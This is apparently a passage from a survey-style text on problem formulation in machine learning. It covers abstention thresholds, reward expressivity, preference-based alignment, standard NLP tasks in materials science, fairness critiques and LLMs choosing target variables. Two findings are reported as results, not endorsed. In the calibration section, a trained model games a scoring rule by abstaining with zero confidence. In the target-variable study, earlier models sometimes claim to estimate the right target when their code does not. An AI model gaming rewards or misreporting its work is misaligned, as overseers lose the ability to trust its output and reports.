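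Stating a different threshold in each prompt would be more flexible, but small models seem unable to follow these thresholds. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point.

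A lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. The larger models in the study by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the penalty, so this failure may not extend to the best current systems.

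Moon also tried applying the threshold with software outside the model, which withheld an answer when the model's estimated chance of being right was too low. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The method worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon had adjusted the estimates on the same kind of questions. When the estimates were adjusted on one set of questions and used on another, it did worse at 0.75 than offering the model "I abstain" as an option.

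Rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately can also have side effects. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) examined a method that scores stated confidence with a logarithmic rule. One model trained this way abstained on 34.5% of the questions in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. This was probably because an abstention counted as a wrong answer, and the rule gives a wrong answer its best score when the model states zero confidence. The model could therefore avoid a penalty by saying "I don't know" with zero confidence.

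None of these schemes specifies how bad a particular error is. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. Users rarely state a threshold, so a chatbot that handled stated penalties perfectly would still have to estimate the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Tasks that a reward cannot express

Preference scores, checkers and grades all reduce quality to a number. In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in a series of situations, called states, and learns to collect as much total reward as possible. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

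Suppose a care robot should give a patient exactly one dose of a drug each day, at breakfast or at dinner, and the robot's state records only which meal it is. Let g₁ and s₁ be the rewards for giving and skipping the dose at breakfast, and g₂ and s₂ the rewards at dinner:

- Breakfast only earns g₁ + s₂.
- Dinner only earns s₁ + g₂.
- Both meals earn g₁ + g₂.
- Neither meal earns s₁ + s₂.

The two safe plans together earn g₁ + g₂ + s₁ + s₂, and so do the two unsafe plans. The designer therefore cannot pick numbers that make each safe plan earn more than either unsafe one.

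The designer could give up flexibility and reward the robot for giving the dose at breakfast and skipping it at dinner. That produces a safe routine, but if something prevents the breakfast dose, the robot will still skip the dose at dinner and the patient will get no medicine.

A better solution is to add to the state whether the patient has already had a dose. So Abel and colleagues' result is partly about how designers describe the situation. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly, so designers can't record everything and have to decide which past events matter.

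Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments and found that in nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment and the acceptable behaviour, which few designers of real systems can provide. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks of three kinds, including those with several objectives and those that require caution about risk.

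The limit matters more for an agent that works for days and retains only a summary of what it has done than for an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot's reward model usually takes in the whole conversation, so it can detect whether the chatbot kept an earlier promise.

### Whether preferences are the right target

A reward that captured every preference perfectly might still be the wrong thing to train on. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* against treating human preferences as the target of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

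One of their objections is that people sometimes can't rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equal. If the options were equal, adding $100 to one should make the person prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

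Another objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. A reader may choose one answer for its kindness and another for its accuracy, but the training data records only the choices. A model trained on the choices alone may not generalise in ways the reader would accept.

Preferences also change, partly in response to the systems that learn from them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences could succeed by changing what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current training methods still treat preferences as uniform and fixed, even when their designers aim for pluralism.

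Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They accept learning from rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off one value against another.

Defenders of preferences can reply that nobody should train on raw preferences. Economists and philosophers have proposed excluding choices influenced by addiction, correcting preferences for known biases, or asking people which preferences they would like to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that each of these methods relies on an outside judgement about which preferences count. This is a good argument against defining good behaviour by preferences alone, but corrected preferences could still be useful evidence of what is good for people.

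The problem of options that can't be ranked also seems less serious for chatbots than it first appears, because a reward model scores answers rather than the options themselves. If somebody asks whether to emigrate, the best answer may explain what they would give up either way and leave the decision to them. A single score can rank that answer above one that simply tells them to go.

People disagree about what a good assistant should do, so negotiating a standard requires someone to decide who takes part and what happens if the negotiation fails. Developers would then have to turn the agreed standard into a training signal, probably with a rubric or more comparisons. The formula for P(a over b) could stay the same, but raters would judge which reply better meets the standard instead of which they like more. For example, someone with a bad business plan may well like a flattering reply more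 and still agree, if asked, that a good adviser would have given an honest one.

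## Reusing a standard formulation

Few teams make all of these choices from scratch. Most start from a *standard formulation*, a task definition that many projects share, along with its methods and benchmarks. Examples include speech recognition, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Newman-Griffis calls these definitions powerful tools because a team that treats its problem as a known task can reuse existing models and methods. But each definition also carries normative decisions about what matters and what can meaningfully be said about a system's inputs. Newman-Griffis considers negotiating between the benefits of reuse and these normative decisions an essential part of using AI in practice, and illustrates the benefits with an example from materials science.

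### Research papers as lists of names

*Named entity recognition* is the task of finding and classifying the names in a text, traditionally those of people, organisations and places. Trewartha, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the advantage of domain-specific pre-training on named entity recognition tasks*, applied it to materials science papers. Researchers now publish so many of these papers that they struggle to answer even simple questions, such as which materials others have already tried for a particular use. The team wanted to turn the papers into a searchable database.

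To reuse the task, the researchers replaced people and places with categories from chemistry. Their first dataset had 800 abstracts about solid materials and seven types of entity, including materials, properties, applications and synthesis methods. The second had 455 abstracts about *doping*, which means adding a little of one substance (the dopant) to another (the host) to change the host's properties. Its three entity types were hosts, dopants and quantities. The third had 85 paragraphs about gold nanoparticles and two entity types, one for nouns such as "rods" and one for descriptive adjectives.

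Most of the other components already existed. The tags follow the begin-inside-outside scheme, with extra tags for the last word of an entity and for one-word entities. K entity types need 4K + 1 tags, so the three datasets use 29, 13 and 9. Software that finds people and places can learn these tags without redesign. The team also reused BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and SciBERT, a version pretrained on scientific papers. The team then pretrained its own version, MatBERT, on about 50 million paragraphs, mostly from materials science.

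MatBERT had the best overall score on every dataset, between 1% and 12% better than the other two models. The two scientific models outperformed BERT most when there were few labeled examples, which is useful in a field where only experts can do the labeling. Training MatBERT took about a month on eight processors, but the team published the model, so other groups don't have to repeat the training.

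In return, the annotators had to attach every piece of information to particular words and give it one of a few types. (The usual limits on overlapping and broken phrases applied too.) Quite a lot of information did not fit:

- Annotators skipped sentences about doped materials that did not refer directly to a host or a dopant by the team's rules. One of the skipped examples reports that a layered form of titanium dioxide had *not* taken up the dopant. A chemist planning a similar experiment would probably want to know that.
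- The team left out the dimensions of the gold particles because the texts contained too few examples, although the particles' properties depend strongly on their size. Trewartha and colleagues add that having fewer labels tends to improve performance, so a team that works towards a better score has a reason to drop information that users need.
- The tags do not record which property or application belongs to which material.

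The last omission matters most for the database. Dunn, Dagdelen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Structured information extraction from complex scientific text with fine-tuned large language models* that their earlier work had produced only a "bag-of-entities". If an abstract mentions three materials and two uses, a search of the tags for any of the six material-use pairs will return that abstract, even if it rules the pair out.

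Adding labels for the links soon becomes unmanageable. Dagdelen, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Structured information extraction from scientific text with large language models*, point out that zinc oxide nanoparticles may be a catalyst even if zinc oxide and nanoparticles in general are not, so links between pairs of entities aren't always enough. Ten types of entity can form 120 combinations of three, and a conventional system needs several labeled examples of each.

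### Scoring the tags and scoring the answers

A good tagging score can hide this problem. Take the sentence "We doped ZnO with Al and TiO₂ with Nb." A perfect tagger marks two hosts and two dopants and scores 100%. A simple program might then link every host to every dopant in the same sentence to work out what was doped with what. It would produce four pairs, two of them wrong. With n hosts that each have their own dopant, the program produces n² pairs and only n are right, so its precision is 1/n.

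Dagdelen and colleagues tested this combination, using MatBERT as the tagger, against systems that produce the links directly. Two of these were large language models that they had trained to write structured records in JSON. On 77 test sentences, the systems achieved these scores for host-dopant pairs:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatBERT tags, linked by sentence | 0.377 | 0.403 | 0.390 |
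| Seq2rel, an earlier system that writes out links | 0.420 | 0.605 | 0.496 |
| GPT-3 with JSON records | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Llama 2 with JSON records | 0.836 | 0.807 | 0.821 |

The missing links can't explain the whole gap. A program that links everything in a sentence can't miss a pair if the tagger found both halves correctly, so the recall of 0.403 means that the tagger made many mistakes. It had done much better on its original test (F1 of 0.82 for dopants and 0.72 for hosts), and Dunn and colleagues suspect that the new sentences were harder. Model size may also contribute to the gap, since GPT-3 and Llama 2 are far larger than MatBERT. Still, the original scores would have been a poor guide to how well the tagger could answer a chemist's question.

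The new formulation also omits some information. In the general version of the records, a material with no name or formula gets no entry, and annotators mostly left out liquids and other non-solid substances. The models also sometimes add information that isn't in the text, such as the correct formula SiO₂ when a paragraph mentioned only "silica".

Old scoring methods suit generated answers poorly. *Mining experimental data from Materials Science literature with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a generated answer can have a very different structure from the text it describes. Dagdelen and colleagues first scored GPT-3's records by exact word matches, then had an expert judge whether each record contained equivalent information. The score rose from 0.354 to 0.704 for descriptions of materials and from 0.537 to 0.832 for applications. A team that kept the old scoring method out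 of habit might have abandoned a system that worked fairly well.

Teams can notice many of these problems with little extra work. Separate scores for each type would have exposed one failure, because the original BERT never predicted the type for descriptive adjectives in the gold nanoparticle data and scored zero on it. MatBERT scored 0.67, though that figure is rough because it is based on only about ten test examples. Keeping a list of relevant sentences that annotators had to skip would show what the types don't cover. The team could also try to answer some of its original questions using only the tags. If a chemist asks which dopants work in zinc oxide and the database can only return papers that mention both, the team learns that the tags don't link dopants to materials before it builds anything large.

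### Critics of abstraction

Some critics argue that computer scientists learn to overlook losses of this kind. Philip Agre, who had trained as an AI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997). He described how researchers took an everyday word such as "planning", gave it a formal definition, and then redescribed many kinds of human activity in those terms, which made it hard for them to imagine alternatives. He proposed a critical technical practice in which people would keep "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in criticism of the field's assumptions.

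Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, think that much technical research has moved beyond the systems Agre had in mind, which relied on symbols and explicit rules. But the habit of redescribing problems to fit existing tools has lasted longer. The materials datasets label "3%" and "crystalline" as named entities, which stretches the idea of a name a long way so that existing software can be used.

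Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, set out five "traps" for researchers who try to make machine learning fair while leaving out the social setting:

| Trap | What designers fail to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Model the whole system that is supposed to be fair | A tool promises equal treatment if judges follow its scores, but judges follow only some of them |
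| Portability | See that a solution for one setting may mislead or do harm in another | A court adopts a method that suited a bank |
| Formalism | Account for parts of fairness that a formula can't capture | The same dismissal can be legal or illegal depending on the employer's reason |
| Ripple effect | Anticipate how a tool changes the people and institutions around it | Judges who see risk scores come to care more about danger and less about rehabilitation |
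| Solutionism | Consider that the best solution may not involve technology | A team keeps improving a tool without asking whether anyone should build it |

The portability trap concerns standard formulations most directly. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning makes this look easy because it sorts problems by task type. A better method for binary classification seems to apply equally to predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee. Fairness researchers often treated their methods as portable too, for instance by designing a "fair wrapper" that fits around any classifier. But every such method relies on assumptions, in some cases that the data reflect the relevant facts accurately, and in others that different groups are basically alike in the respect that matters. Either assumption may be true in one setting and false in another.

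Selbst and colleagues think the usual technical remedy, *transfer learning*, is too limited. It adapts a model to a new setting by treating the change as a shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y). But a bank and a court could have data with exactly the same distribution, leaving no shift to correct, and still need different decision thresholds. Suppose the bank thinks lending to someone who defaults is four times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid. By the threshold rule for biopsies, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the court thinks jailing someone who would have come to the hearing is four times as bad as releasing someone who won't, it should jail only people whose risk of not appearing is at least 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. At a risk of 40%, the bank should refuse the loan and the court should release the person.

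Changing only the threshold may be enough to reuse the model in this example, and many systems make the threshold easy to adjust. This adjustment works less well when the target variable means something different in the new context. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which also contrasts loans with detention before trial, criticizes researchers for drawing a boundary around a system and then assuming that the same boundary suits a new context. A missed payment and a missed court date are both "failures" in a dataset, but a court can send a reminder or arrange transport, and a formulation taken from lending includes neither option.

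Selbst and colleagues argue that even two courts may differ too much to share a system. They borrow the idea of a "script" from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied why French generators and light bulbs failed in West Africa. The engineers had designed for a certain way of using and paying for electricity, but hadn't considered how villages might share a generator. Labeling code "fair" can cause similar trouble, because the label encourages people to use the code where its assumptions don't hold. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) provides some evidence of this from industry, citing research in which practitioners found ready-made fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own work. A more recent review, *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), still describes the toolkits as "plug-and-play".

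Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to definitions of fairness that "live inside a model's limited environment". Most of these definitions compare statistics between groups. Suppose one tool misclassifies 35% of both Black and white defendants, while another misclassifies 12% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants. A test for equal error rates would pass the first tool and fail the second, although the second makes fewer errors in both groups. Green and Hu argue that researchers debating COMPAS concentrated on the gap between groups and paid less attention to the high error rates in both. A comparison between groups also can't show whether the tool has a just purpose.

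They similarly criticize the phrase "the impossibility of fairness", which researchers used for a proof that certain statistical measures can't all be equal at once. The proof is sound, but it concerns three measures, and people who take it to be about fairness in general may conclude that every outcome is equally defensible.

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a designer may not know the right standard. Under *normative uncertainty*, a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it. A website might have a settled rule about offensive posts, and more labeled posts would help a model apply it. Under *normative indeterminacy*, the people concerned have never agreed on a standard, so there is nothing for the model to learn. A standard formulation can make indeterminacy look like uncertainty, because it comes with labels and a score to improve.

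Some of the resulting decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls *hard choices*. The options differ in kind, and neither is better, but they aren't equal either, so the choice can matter a great deal. Chang had individuals in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. They want developers to give affected people ways to influence the design, including after the system is in use.

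Amironesei, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Notes on Problem Formulation in Machine Learning*, blame an "ethos of speed" for the lack of such discussion. They want developers to treat formulating a problem as work in its own right, done before solving it. They make three main proposals. Developers should write histories of their metrics, documenting where each came from and how it has affected particular populations. They should be pluralist about the values that metrics serve. And the people affected should be able to contest the result. The article is short, and they say little about how a company under commercial pressure would do any of this, but the first proposal is concrete enough to try.

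### The case for common tasks

Much of this criticism also applies to formulations that a team invents for itself. CarCorp's own rule that a good lead has a credit score above 500 contained as many unexamined assumptions as any benchmark. But a shared formulation is public, so critics can examine it. Keyes could criticise binary labels across gender recognition research because nearly every paper used them, whereas outsiders know about CarCorp's rule only because a researcher was working inside the company.

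Reusing a standard formulation also lets people compare methods. David Donoho, a statistician, argued in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) that much of machine learning's success came from the "common task framework", which consists of a public training dataset, a group of competitors with the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data. Competitors can't choose a test that favors their own method, and a newcomer with a better method can quickly show that it is better.

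The materials datasets are a small example of this. *MatSciBERT* (2021) introduced another language model for the field and tested it against SciBERT on a public dataset with the same seven entity types. *Accelerated materials language processing enabled by GPT* (2023) used all three datasets to compare GPT-based models with earlier ones. If each group had devised its own entity types and labels, readers could not have used the scores to tell which system was best.

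Some of the critics' proposals, such as writing a history of a metric's effects on different populations, depend on several teams using the same metric. Measures such as equal error rates have long been used and disputed, so a team that adopts one can learn what went wrong elsewhere.

*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) defends general guidance while accepting that the portability trap is real. It offers a chart to help developers pick a fairness measure for their context, and concedes that the chart may sometimes be too prescriptive. But it argues that this risk shouldn't stop anyone from writing guidelines, provided that developers who work across cultures get careful input from members of those cultures. This seems reasonable, since a small company with no guidance is more likely to pick a measure at random than to hold a long public consultation.

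People who work on the same task often disagree about what it is, though the defence assumes they agree. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, reviewed papers and surveyed practitioners on eight language tasks, including question answering, and found that researchers generally had not defined the tasks clearly or consistently. They distinguish disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how to measure success at it. Developers whose systems score similarly on a question-answering benchmark can still disagree about whether it tests understanding or looking things up.

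Researchers also often don't say what a standard task is for. Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, examined how 49 highly cited papers on hate speech explained their purpose. They counted 64.47% of the explanations as vague. The most common kind, at 44.74%, described a way to detect toxic content without saying who would act on the results or how. Their examples of vagueness include an earlier paper by Ousidhoum. Papers that openly aimed at scientific understanding did not count as vague.

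A moderator who reviews flagged posts needs to know why each one was flagged, while a system that deletes posts automatically needs very few false alarms. "Hate speech detection" covers both, so authors can use the term without saying which they mean. Chamoun and colleagues didn't compare these papers with work on unusual tasks, though, so their figures can't show that standard tasks cause this vagueness.

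Reuse can narrow a field as well. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) traced dataset use in machine learning from 2015 to 2020. They found that research communities increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, many of which came from other tasks, and that researchers at a few elite institutions had created much of what the field used. Defenders of common tasks would expect some concentration, because comparing methods requires shared tests, but it gives a few groups a lot of influence over what everyone else counts as progress. Green and Hu had noticed the same pattern in fairness research, where many papers relied on either the COMPAS data or a dataset about adults' incomes. A method that works on those two datasets may still fail in a school or a hospital.

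### Language models as the shared formulation

Since then, general-purpose language models have become a kind of standard formulation. A developer gives the model a task description and a text, and gets text back, whether the job is finding dopants or sorting complaints. This removes much of the pressure to fit a problem to an existing set of tags. *Ontology-conformal recognition of materials entities using language models* notes that one model can find entities, work out which expressions refer to the same thing and link the entities, whereas a chain of specialised models tends to pass errors from one step to the next.

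The more convenient approach was less accurate, at least in that study. With ten examples of each type of entity in the prompt, the general models recognised entities only moderately well. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* warns that prompt-based systems tend to extract a material, a value and a unit that appear close together in short passages, so they miss information that is more spread out. Models have improved quickly, and these results may already understate what the best ones can do. However, the missed information is partly due to the prompts, and a better model won't extract information that its instructions leave out.

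Teams that use the same model share its mistakes as well as a task definition. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Some extra agreement is unsurprising, since certain wrong answers tempt people too. Models with the same provider or a similar architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Choosing a second supplier therefore protects a buyer less than they might expect.

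Correlated errors can do harm even if no individual system gets worse. If three employers' screening systems each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three will reject the same good applicant 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use the same model with the same instructions, the figure is 20%. Each employer would measure the same error rate in both cases, so none would find the problem by checking its own system, and the rejected applicants would put it down to bad luck.

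Shared errors also weaken developers' checks. When one language model grades another, it will tend to approve a mistake it would have made itself. Training data might have a similar problem. To save time, Dagdelen and colleagues had a partly trained model draft records for a human expert to correct. The expert spent 57% less time per abstract when the model had been trained on 300 examples than when it had been trained on one. An expert correcting a plausible draft may overlook missing information that they would have noticed when writing the record from scratch, though the study didn't test for this.

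If thousands of teams use one model, though, somebody will probably discover a serious error, and one repair can help everyone. With a closed model, only the owner can make that repair. Dagdelen and colleagues point out that the owner can also change the model or withdraw access at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce. By contrast, anyone can keep a copy of an old dataset of tagged abstracts and check it ten years later.

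### Adopting, adapting or starting afresh

Whether to reuse a formulation depends on what people will do with the output. A librarian who wants every paper that mentions zinc oxide can use standard named entity recognition without changes. The tags provide what the librarian needs, the methods are mature, and a shared benchmark gives some idea of which system to pick. Inventing a new scheme would cost money and make the result harder to check.

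Adapting a standard task makes sense when it finds the right entities but loses information about them. *MuLMS* (2023), a collection of annotated materials papers, keeps ordinary entity types but allows some to be nested inside others, so that a value can contain a number and a unit. It also adds relations and a structure for whole measurements. *PcMSP* (2022) covers instructions for making materials and divides substances by their role, such as final product or intermediate. Roles are hard for a tagger to assign because the same compound can be the product of one recipe and an ingredient in another. *Dataset of Solution-based Inorganic Materials Synthesis Recipes Extracted from the Scientific Literature* (2021) addresses this problem with two models. The first finds the materials, and the second receives the text with each material replaced by the same placeholder, so it has to infer the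 role from the surrounding words.

These adaptations preserve some comparability, because other groups can still test their taggers on the basic entity types. Each addition makes results a little less comparable and requires more work from expert annotators. After enough additions, a new task would be simpler than the adapted one.

A new formulation is better when the standard task uses the wrong basic unit. A chemist who needs to know which dopant went into which host needs records that pair the two, and tags provide these only indirectly. A new formulation is also better when the construct differs. A benefits tool that follows the social model of disability needs to detect barriers such as a building without a lift, and adding labels for impairments won't help it do that.

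Language models have greatly reduced the labour of creating a new formulation. GPT-3, now several generations old, needed only about 20 examples to learn a simple new output format, although it needed more to fill it in accurately. Saving labour is therefore a weaker reason to adopt a standard task than it was when Trewartha and colleagues built their taggers. Comparison with other work and outside scrutiny are now stronger reasons. A team that creates its own task can keep part of both by publishing its annotation rules, including what it told annotators to skip.

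It can also report a score on the old task alongside the new one. Someone with a record of which dopant went into which host can easily list the materials it mentions, though not their exact positions in the text. Recovering the record from the list requires rereading the paper.

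## How analysts and language models make these choices

People who formulate prediction problems rarely get to collect the data they want. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they arrive at a target variable. The interviewees described past projects and worked through a hypothetical one, so the researchers could watch them reason about a new problem.

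### Making do with the data at hand

The interviewees had to find targets for constructs such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing or a patient's need for care. Guerdan and colleagues found that they tried to satisfy five criteria. A hospital that wants to predict need might put them as questions like these:

- Validity: does the target represent need, or something else, such as spending?
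- Simplicity: can the doctors who will use the predictions understand what the target means?
- Predictability: can a model predict it well from the records the hospital has?
- Portability: would the same target work at another hospital?
- Resource requirements: how much data, time and money does it take?

These criteria often conflict. A nurse's assessment of every patient might be a more valid measure of need than a count of diagnoses, but it would take up nurses' time, and another hospital may not have such assessments.

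When a target fails one of the criteria, data scientists reformulate the problem. Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies, including *swapping* and *composing*. Swapping replaces one candidate target with another, as the car-finance team did when it turned to credit scores. Composing combines several outcomes into one target to cover more of the project's purpose. Data scientists try a strategy, check the result against the criteria, and repeat with another until the target seems good enough. Some give up on the project if nothing works.

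Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is available. They compare data scientists with the programmers Sherry Turkle studied. Through the mid-1980s, teachers told programmers to plan a program from the top down before writing it, but Turkle found that both novices and experts often moved pieces of code around until something worked.

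According to Guerdan and colleagues, advice on measurement has a similar problem because it comes largely from social scientists, who can define a construct first and collect data afterwards. To measure proficiency in mathematics, for example, they can write a test and give it to students. A data scientist is more likely to receive scores from a test that somebody else wrote for another purpose, so advice about designing the test comes too late. Most software for data scientists doesn't help either, because it is designed for people who have already chosen a target.

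This explains why people don't follow the textbook, but it doesn't show that their improvised targets are valid. The interviewees often admitted that their targets were imperfect, although some had found inventive solutions that would have been hard to plan. Data scientists usually have a score for predictability but not for validity, so one who keeps adjusting a target until it looks good enough could lose a lot of validity without noticing. We can't tell how often that happens from fifteen people's accounts of their own work.

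### The pull of a good score

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested for this in a controlled study with 48 participants. They write the construct as Y\* and the proxy as Y. If Y\* is whether a patient has long COVID, the analyst builds Y from outcomes that the dataset does contain, U, such as diagnosis codes and answers to a survey:

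Y = g(U)

A model f then predicts Y from the inputs X. A computer can choose f by testing predictions against the data, but choosing g takes knowledge of the subject, because nobody recorded Y\*.

The participants chose proxies with one of four versions of a tool. One version recommended the most relevant proxies first, and another recommended the ones that models predicted best. A third recommended the *Pareto front*, which contains every candidate that no other candidate beats on both counts. The fourth left people to explore without recommendations. With these invented scores for long COVID, the Pareto front would contain the first three candidates:

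| Candidate proxy | Relevance | Predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's diagnosis of long COVID | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Fatigue six months after infection | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Any hospital visit within a year | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Any new prescription within a year | 0.2 | 0.80 |

New prescriptions are ruled out because hospital visits are both more relevant and easier to predict. The relevance-first version would start with the diagnosis, and the performance-first version would start with hospital visits.

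Fast feedback made exploration much more efficient. It also tended to strengthen what Guo and colleagues call "performance bias", in which people favour targets that models predict well even when those targets don't fit the goal. This happened both with the performance-first version and when people explored freely. The versions that showed relevance, alone or alongside performance, led people to targets that fitted the goal better. Yet participants rated their choices about the same in every condition, so those who had drifted towards a target that was easy to predict gave no sign of being less satisfied with it.

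The result for free exploration probably matters most in practice, because those participants were in roughly the same position as an analyst using ordinary modelling software, which shows an accuracy figure for every target but nothing about relevance.

Preferring a more predictable target is sometimes reasonable. Guo and colleagues point out that doctors would ideally like a warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, 12 hours before it starts. The signs may be too faint that early, and a reliable warning 3 or 6 hours ahead could save more lives than an unreliable one at 12. The drift toward predictable targets is a problem when people don't realise they are making this trade-off.

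The study also needed a proxy for relevance and used text similarity, which could favour misleading columns. A column described as "spending on health needs" is worded much like "health need", but the hospital algorithm that predicted costs shows that spending can be a poor substitute for need. The participants came from STEM majors and may have known less about the datasets' subjects than practising specialists would. Specialists might rely less on the scores, though they might also trust their own first choice too much.

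### Language models and past decisions

A language model can now write all the code for a prediction project and choose the target along the way. Zhang and Coston tested whether models choose the target well when past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the problem, a list of the columns and ten example rows, and asked for Python code.

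In each of the test's three settings, the decision maker needs to know what will happen without intervention. A child-welfare worker wants to know whether a child will be referred again within six months if nobody investigates. A health system wants to know what a patient will cost without a care programme, and an employment service wants to know what a jobseeker will earn without training.

The prompt had seven versions. The shortest gave only the task and the data. Three others explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions, with increasing detail about the target. A fifth stated the target in formal notation and told the model to assume ignorability. A sixth told the model to train on untreated cases and explained why. The seventh and fullest combined the formal target, the ignorability assumption and the training procedure. Each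 model answered each version 30 times per dataset, for 9,240 responses in total.

Code passed if it trained on untreated cases only or weighted them as in the hotline example. It also passed if it used the past decision as an input and then set that input to "no intervention" when making predictions. The pass rates for three of the seven prompts were:

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
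|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | Six earlier models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Task and data only | Five newer models | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Setting described, target left implicit | Six earlier models | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Setting described, target left implicit | Five newer models | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Six earlier models | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

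The newer models can clearly use the technique, since they did so in 448 of 450 responses when given a plain description of the setting, but they don't reliably use it unprompted. Results for child welfare varied widely even among these models. With the shortest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24 of 30 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7 of 30, and the other three models passed 3 of 90 combined.

The high rate for employment may partly reflect memory. The data come from a job-training experiment that researchers have used for decades to study cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen that literature. Zhang and Coston renamed the columns and slightly altered the numbers in the published datasets, but some responses still named the sources. The models couldn't rely on memory in this way with a new dataset from a local agency.

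The failures in healthcare may do less damage than the others, though they look the worst. Only about 0.9% of the patients in the data had joined the care programme. Even if the programme halved their costs, and patients were otherwise alike, it would lower the average recorded cost by only 0.009 × 0.5 = 0.45%. Ignoring past decisions would then put the average prediction off by less than half a percent. The error could be much larger among the sickest patients if most of those who joined came from that group.

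In healthcare, code that passes still predicts cost, so it has all the problems of that proxy. Zhang and Coston didn't test whether the models' output would include objections to this proxy.

Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. With the shortest prompt, this happened in 57% of the newer models' responses for child welfare, 40% for healthcare and 14% for employment. One employment response warned that its predictions assumed the historical mix of people with and without training. Among the responses that left the problem in the code, 63 of the 86 for child welfare and 25 of the 60 for healthcare gave a similar warning. A warning is useful to an analyst who reads it and understands its implications, but the code will rank children whether or not the analyst does.

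Earlier models also sometimes claimed to estimate the right target when their code or explanation was wrong. They did this in 3.8% of responses to the shortest prompt and 8.1% of responses when the prompt described the setting in plain language. So describing the goal sometimes changed what a model claimed without changing what its code did. Newer models made such false claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses.

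Models often wrote correct code without stating the assumptions it relied on. When the prompt told them to train on untreated cases, the earlier models named at least one assumption in only 2.4% of their passing responses, and the newer models in 21.1%. An analyst who gets only the code has no reason to ask whether ignorability holds.

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, graded the responses. An author checked 105 of the newer models' responses by hand and agreed with Claude's verdict on the code in 104 of them, so the main figures are probably sound. The researchers didn't run the code or study how analysts would use it.

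### Experts who follow an agent's lead

An expert who works with the model could in theory catch a bad formulation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the underlying study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference. The practitioners spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend either offering the service to all farms or stopping it.

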